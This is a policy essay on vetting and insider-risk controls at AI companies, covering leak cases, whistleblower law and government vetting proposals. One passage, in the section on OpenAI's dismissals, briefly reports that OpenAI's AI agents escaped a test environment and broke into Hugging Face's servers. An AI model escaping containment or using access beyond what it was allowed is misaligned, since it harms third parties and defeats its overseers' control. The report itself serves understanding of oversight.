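Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 he shared classified information with people he knew on Discord, a chat service. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to fifteen years in prison.

The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders in continuous vetting by late 2021, so Teixeira was presumably under it while he was leaking. It could not have helped much, because reading files he didn't need and typing them into a chat room created no arrest record or bad debt for the vetting to detect.

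His colleagues had much better evidence. The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that supervisors had seen Teixeira taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and told him to stop. A month later they ordered him to stop digging into intelligence he did not need for his job. Early in 2023 someone saw him doing it again. He kept his access throughout. Several people in the unit did not tell security officials everything they knew, some because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general concluded that a full report would probably have ended the leak several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined fifteen people.

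An engineer at an AI company may hesitate to report a friend for fear that the company will overreact, for example by posting a guard at the friend's desk. The company could make its first response small and reversible, such as suspending one permission for two days while someone outside the team asks questions. It should also set a rule for repeated warnings, because Teixeira's supervisors noticed the problem and spoke to him about it but did not stop him from continuing.

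### What a private company can copy

An AI company can repeat its **record checks** if employees consent, but the law limits what it may use. California employers generally can't act on an arrest that didn't lead to a conviction, though they may ask about one that is still awaiting trial. They may order credit reports only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets, which would cover an engineer who can copy model weights but probably not a recruiter. At the government's alert rate, a company with 200 such engineers would handle about nine alerts a year, but it would probably receive fewer because it can't search the same databases.

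Credit reports can miss an employee who is being paid to spy. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, had plenty of money once Moscow was paying him, so a credit report would have made him look safer. Banks had reported some of his large cash deposits to the Treasury, but a private employer can't see those reports.

**Duties to report** foreign approaches, outside payments and second jobs don't require government data. They most help an honest engineer whose cousin starts asking odd questions about work, because the engineer has someone to call before the cousin demands anything. This works only if engineers who call aren't automatically taken off a project.

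**Monitoring** is most promising around the time employees leave. When someone resigns, the security team can review at least the previous month of their downloads and transfers. At Google, such a review would have found Linwei Ding's last uploads but not the ones from nineteen months earlier, so people with privileged access also need some monitoring year-round. The tiers in the SL5 draft concentrate monitoring on these people.

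Employees who change roles should need new approval for their access, and their old permissions should expire unless a manager renews them. When someone leaves, the company should close all their accounts, change shared passwords and revoke the keys that automated agents use. It should do this the same day, because more than half of the saboteurs CERT studied had already left their employer when they attacked.

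| Measure | What a company can do alone | What needs the government |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated record checks | Search court records and sanctions lists; order credit reports for some jobs | FBI arrest notices, terrorism databases, banks' reports on suspicious money |
| Reports of foreign contacts | Require them and ask follow-up questions | Finding out whether the contact works for an intelligence service |
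| Monitoring at work | Review logs, downloads and badge records | Warnings that a foreign service is targeting an employee |
| New approval after a role change | Recheck the person and remove old permissions | A search of counterintelligence files |
| Exit procedure | Close accounts, recover devices, review recent copying | Little |

### False alarms and lost trust

Thieves are so rare that nearly all alerts will concern honest people, as with failed polygraphs. The harm from these alerts depends on how the company responds. Suspending an engineer for a week over an innocent backup may delay a training run and leave the engineer wondering who complained.

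Employees who expect punishment will also disclose less, and may hide a debt that the company could have helped with. Vetting that feels arbitrary can even create the kind of grievance that preceded most of CERT's sabotage cases. Fair treatment is therefore partly a security measure, though nobody has measured how much theft it prevents at AI companies.

The misuse of logs against dissenters is harder to prevent. The logs that show an engineer copying weights can also show a researcher writing to a journalist or gathering evidence of a safety failure. Either case may involve confidential files and an outsider, and the managers who decide what counts as misconduct may be the people the researcher is criticising.

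### OpenAI's dismissals

OpenAI has an insider-risk team whose work includes keeping model weights from leaving the company. It dismissed some of the team's members in 2025, according to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, which relies on a report by the technology news site The Information.

OpenAI has dismissed safety staff over confidential information more than once. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he was fired partly because he had sent the board a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak against foreign espionage. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

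In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident, made public in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

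The three described their dismissals in a letter and in posts on 8 October, summarised in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT never finished doing so. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced models possible to monitor and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety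 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

OpenAI rejects this account. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that some of the information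 concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure.

OpenAI has not made its evidence public, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both sides may be partly right, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a system safer. Details about infrastructure could help a thief, and a company is entitled to protect them even from well-meaning staff.

If Wang's account is accurate, this was a routine failure of access control. A system that cancelled unused permissions would have closed the mailbox, and there would have been nothing to accuse her of. Another simple precaution, suggested by Korbak's account, is to give anyone who deals with outside evaluators a written list of what they may share.

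### Which whistleblowers the law protects

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Whether the law would treat the dismissed employees as whistleblowers depends largely on whom they told. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that California protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who disclose information to the press or private organisations. On that reading, disclosures to METR, a private organisation, would not be protected. Bullock, whom Nolan quotes, withheld judgement on the dismissals but thought the law probably shouldn't protect that kind of disclosure.

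California's general whistleblower law covers employees who reasonably believe that someone has broken the law. SB 53 added protection for warnings about some dangers that are not yet illegal. It covers staff whose work involves the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The text is on FindLaw.

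The threshold for those warnings is high. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a researcher may find it very difficult to estimate such numbers for a new technology. The law does not protect contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour, or outside evaluators. It is also unclear which employees the law protects. On a broad reading, it could cover anyone who works on information security, which might include members of an insider-risk team.

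Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Staff can trust the channel only to the extent that the people who run it are separate from the people who monitor staff. If the insider-risk team can use login records to identify who filed a report, the channel isn't anonymous in practice.

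State fines for retaliation cannot exceed $10,000 per violation, which would not deter a frontier developer, but an employee can also sue. Under a narrower federal protection, people are not liable under trade-secret law for giving a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

No federal whistleblower law is written for AI staff, but Congress had several proposals before it in August 2026. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) compares them and rates a bill from Senator Grassley as the strongest. Grassley also co-wrote the letter asking AI companies how they vet their staff. His bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. Grassley and Senator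 Chris Coons proposed a version for the annual defence bill that also covers contractors.

A company can reduce the risk of misuse without waiting for Congress. It could forbid its insider-risk team from searching for employees' contact with regulators, and require the team to get approval from someone outside a safety researcher's chain of management before reading that researcher's messages. It should also record the reasons for an investigation on the day it begins. Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A dated record from before the report would help an honest company prove this.

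## Should the government vet AI company staff?

AI companies should probably keep deciding who gets privileged access, while the government checks those people against files that no employer can see. In June 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to form security partnerships with willing companies. These may include help with vetting, but it is unclear whether any company has received it. If officials made the access decisions, they could investigate people more deeply than an employer can, but they would also gain power over companies in conflict with the government. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is a good reason to worry about how they would use that power.

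### One engineer, three arrangements

Imagine a developer wants to give Marin, an engineer, access to its model weights. Her record is clean and her referees praise her. But US intelligence has overheard a foreign spy service discussing how to reach her through her brother, who is in debt.

If companies vet alone, the developer never learns about that conversation, and Marin gets her access. If the government assists, the developer, with her consent, sends her name to an agency. The agency recommends limits on her access, and the developer decides whether to follow the advice. If the government decides, an official reads the whole file and makes a binding decision about her access.

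American AI companies now mostly vet their staff without government help, and there is a good case for leaving it that way. It lets them hire quickly, recruit people of any nationality and keep employees' private lives out of government files. Companies also held the evidence that mattered most in the known cases. Google's logs recorded Linwei Ding's uploads, for example, and an intelligence agency was unlikely to learn about them first.

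Companies have too little reason to screen their staff thoroughly. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign power that plants a hidden way into an AI system for use in a future war. The company's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so it has little financial reason to look for the person who planted it. A legal minimum for screening, like the one for banks, could correct that without the government vetting anyone, but Marin's employer still wouldn't know about her brother.

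### The partnerships ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, is mainly about getting AI into the military and intelligence agencies faster. Section 4(c), which concerns AI companies' own security, gave the heads of the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence community and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies".

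"Assisting with personnel vetting" is one of six things these partnerships "may" include, alongside sharing intelligence about threats and helping to protect data centres. The agencies could therefore have met the deadline without helping to vet anyone. The memorandum doesn't define assistance, which could mean a briefing on interview questions or a search of classified files for every engineer's name. Section 4(c) gives no role to the FBI, which leads counterintelligence inside the United States.

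There is little public sign of what followed. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA's web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes partnerships open to companies and work on technical vulnerabilities and good security practice, but does not mention vetting. The Commerce Department has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but these cover research and the testing of models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

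The government's silence about vetting AI company staff is weak evidence that it isn't doing so, because an agency checking a laboratory's engineers would have good reason not to announce it. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. Those measures could include vetting.

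### Nevo's version of assistance

Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, proposes a national programme to make RAND's fifth security level available before the country needs it. Under the programme, CISA would design a screening process for staff with access to sensitive systems, together with DCSA, the agency that investigates people for security clearances. The process would have to balance security against the speed of hiring. Nevo leaves open whether companies would have to use the process.

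Staff would also get a clear way to contact the government if someone threatened them or they noticed something suspicious. In the longer run, people who could single-handedly undermine the security of an important system might need special protection. This emphasis on protection is useful because most discussions of vetting treat engineers only as suspects, when a loyal engineer may also be threatened.

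Under the plan, teams from the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would also attack important AI systems every quarter, sometimes using an insider's login. These exercises would show how much a dishonest engineer could steal, without requiring anyone to judge the character of individual staff.

Nevo also wants key people in the industry to get security clearances faster, so that intelligence agencies can share classified warnings with companies. A developer might need only a few cleared people for that, and nobody would need a clearance to work on its models.

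The proposal accepts that Congress may have to change employment law, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. The commission's rules for power plants are a good model. They require the operator to check a worker's identity, past jobs, credit and FBI record, and to arrange a psychological assessment, before the worker can enter sensitive areas unescorted. The government sets the standard and supplies the criminal records, but the operator decides whom to approve. A worker it turns away can get the reasons and an independent review inside the company.

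CISA may struggle to do its part. Horizon's June 2026 guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that the agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

### Where the idea of government clearances came from

In early 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, published an action plan commissioned by the State Department. The plan proposed a new agency to license the development of the most powerful models. Licences would apply to companies and their models, though the agency could presumably make staff vetting a condition.

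Leopold Aschenbrenner went further that June in *Situational Awareness*, an essay he published two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He wanted research staff to hold security clearances, undergo extreme vetting and work in secure facilities under constant monitoring. He also expected that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running a project to build superhuman AI. In 2025 Gladstone examined how such a project could withstand Chinese espionage.

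Clearances make much more sense inside a government project than at a private company. If the state directs the work and classifies the results, it has to decide who sees them, as it does for missile designs. Aschenbrenner's argument for clearances is therefore only as strong as the argument for a government project, or for classifying a commercial model's weights. Someone who rejects both can still want the government to share what it knows about Marin.

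The idea has made little progress in Washington since. On 21 July 2026 four former officials and security experts told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies were doing too little to protect AI companies from spies. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said Chinese intelligence would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the witnesses asked for more counterintelligence work by the government, but does not mention any call for clearances or government vetting.

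The administration has taken a similar position. Its executive order of 2 June explicitly rules out mandatory government licensing of new models, according to Defense One (2026). An order requiring federal approval for the engineers who handle those models would fit badly with that policy, so Congress would probably have to create any mandatory vetting system.

### What the government knows

The best argument for involving the government is that it may know about foreign ties that no private investigator could find. Searching the FBI's investigation files for 200 engineers would cost only $4,800 at the price DCSA charges federal agencies. The Privacy Act generally stops agencies from passing on records about citizens and permanent residents without their consent, but each engineer could sign a release.

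Most searches would find no record, and a manager could easily mistake that for approval. The files cover only people an agency has already noticed, and the July witnesses gave reasons to think agencies have noticed too few. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American companies. A developer would need to treat an empty result as no information and keep doing its own interviews and monitoring.

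Agencies may also prefer not to share what they know. If officials warn the developer about Marin, the foreign service may work out that someone is listening to its calls. The FBI might want to leave a suspect in place while it builds a case. Having the government make the decision solves neither problem, because refusing Marin would reveal just as much. An agency could reduce the risk by asking the company to move her under an ordinary pretext, such as a reorganisation, but that would mean deceiving an employee who may have done nothing wrong.

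### How long companies would wait

Contractors' staff currently wait about eight months for a Top Secret clearance, and companies can wait longer for their own clearances. Anthropic got its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Supporters of having the government decide can answer that it could process a few hundred AI engineers first, and that new hires could start with interim access. Priority treatment might work, but interim access is a poor solution for people who handle weights, because a thief needs only days to steal them. The developer would have to keep a new engineer away from the weights until the government decided, and might lose the engineer to a company abroad while waiting.

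Assistance has a large advantage here because searching files for one name takes far less work than a full investigation. The developer could also set its own deadline and go ahead if the agency hadn't replied, which would help small companies most. RAND studied seven US security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and warned that overly strict rules for AI could slow innovation and shut out small firms.

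### Foreign researchers

Clearances normally go only to US citizens. If Congress copied that rule, American laboratories would lose many of the researchers they depend on, at least for work with model weights. The Federation of American Scientists argues that when officials deny a scientist a federal research grant over institutional ties, the scientist still has the idea and may take it to a foreign government. An engineer barred from working on a model would likewise keep what they had learned about building it.

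Congress wouldn't have to copy the citizenship rule. The nuclear plant rules admit foreign nationals after extra checks on their immigration status, and a system for AI could do the same. If it covered only privileged access, a researcher who failed the vetting could still do most jobs at the company. But officials would decide who passes, and some have already considered barring all foreign staff from frontier models. They probably wouldn't clear many engineers from China.

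Voluntary government assistance with vetting carries a legal risk for employers that its supporters tend to overlook. Title VII's national-security exception applies only when a federal programme imposes a requirement on the job, so it would not cover an employer that followed voluntary advice. If an agency recommended against most of a developer's Chinese-born engineers and the developer followed the advice, those engineers could sue it for discrimination. The developer might not be able to defend itself, because it would never have seen the agency's reasons. A formal government decision under a statute would protect the employer much better. Just Security favours recommendations because they let sensitive information stay with the government. That is a real benefit, but Congress would need to address the legal risk to employers.

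### Privacy and appeal

Any government check gives officials a list of the people who guard the country's most valuable models, along with whatever those people disclose about their debts and relatives. Hackers have stolen files like these from the government before. Companies that vet staff on their own also hold sensitive files, but a thief would have to break into several companies to get them all.

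An informal recommendation may be harder for an engineer to appeal than the formal refusal of a clearance, which a contractor's employee can usually contest at a hearing. NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so Marin couldn't use it to challenge an agency's advice against her.

Marin would need some protection even though the developer makes the final decision, because few managers would overrule a warning from an intelligence agency and risk the blame if it proved right. The agency should build that protection in from the start. Besides giving her a summary and a chance to respond, it could have a second official who hadn't seen the first recommendation review the file. The nuclear rules show that an ordinary employer can run such a review.

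Formal rights have limits too. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, and courts have generally been reluctant to review those reasons as well. If Congress wanted judges to examine refusals at AI companies, it would have to write that into the law.

### Power over a company in a dispute

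Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon began over how the military could use Claude, the company's model. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In mid-February 2026 a senior Pentagon official said "we are going to make sure they pay a price", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke a wartime production law to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products,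 and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company right after declaring it a danger. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a separate designation under a different law. The majority said the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States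 Department of War*).

According to Lin's ruling, Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons were already in place when the Pentagon's security agency approved the company for Top Secret work. Anthropic had passed 18 months of government vetting, but the Pentagon still labelled it a risk once officials wanted different terms.

Hegseth mainly used the Pentagon's power over contracts against Anthropic. A company can lose its military contracts and still sell to everyone else, as Anthropic did. If the Pentagon had also decided who could handle the weights of commercial models, it could have stopped approving the engineers who keep Claude running. Officials could have done this without announcing it, by delaying a dozen cases for a year and citing a classified file each time. Lin could identify retaliation partly because officials had boasted about it in public.

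The government has already used clearances against a company. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity firm. The firm employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees had clearances, so the damage was small. A frontier developer would be in a far worse position if every engineer working on model weights needed government approval.

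Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, defends the Pentagon. He argues in a statement published by the institute that a company is free to turn down military work, but can't build itself into military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a fair reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it doesn't justify control over who works on a product the Pentagon isn't buying. Defence and technology figures objected on similar grounds in a letter to Congress, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026), and called the use of the designation against an American company a dangerous precedent.

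Vetting could add to the government's leverage over AI companies, though a sceptic could say it already has so much that the difference would be small. In June a single export-control letter cut Anthropic's foreign staff off from its newest models overnight. But that cutoff also affected customers everywhere, caused an outcry and ended after 18 days. Slow paperwork for a few engineers would attract much less attention, and the company might hesitate to complain while it was waiting for the next approval.

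Congress could reduce the danger by giving the decisions to an agency that doesn't buy AI, requiring automatic approval if the agency misses a deadline, and letting judges see the files. Those rules would help against delay but would do less against an official who sincerely believes that a troublesome company's engineers can't be trusted.

Voluntary assistance is safer because a company can opt out, though the offer in NSPM-11 comes with some pressure. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no company should be able to stop the military from using an AI system the military depends on. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

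Both the NSA and DCSA belong to the Pentagon. If Anthropic asked either for help, it would be giving the names of the people who guard its model weights to a department it is fighting in court. It could instead ask the Energy Department, which NSPM-11 also names and which has long cleared people to work on nuclear weapons. Anthropic would still be giving the names to a department that answers to the same president, but not to the customer it refused.
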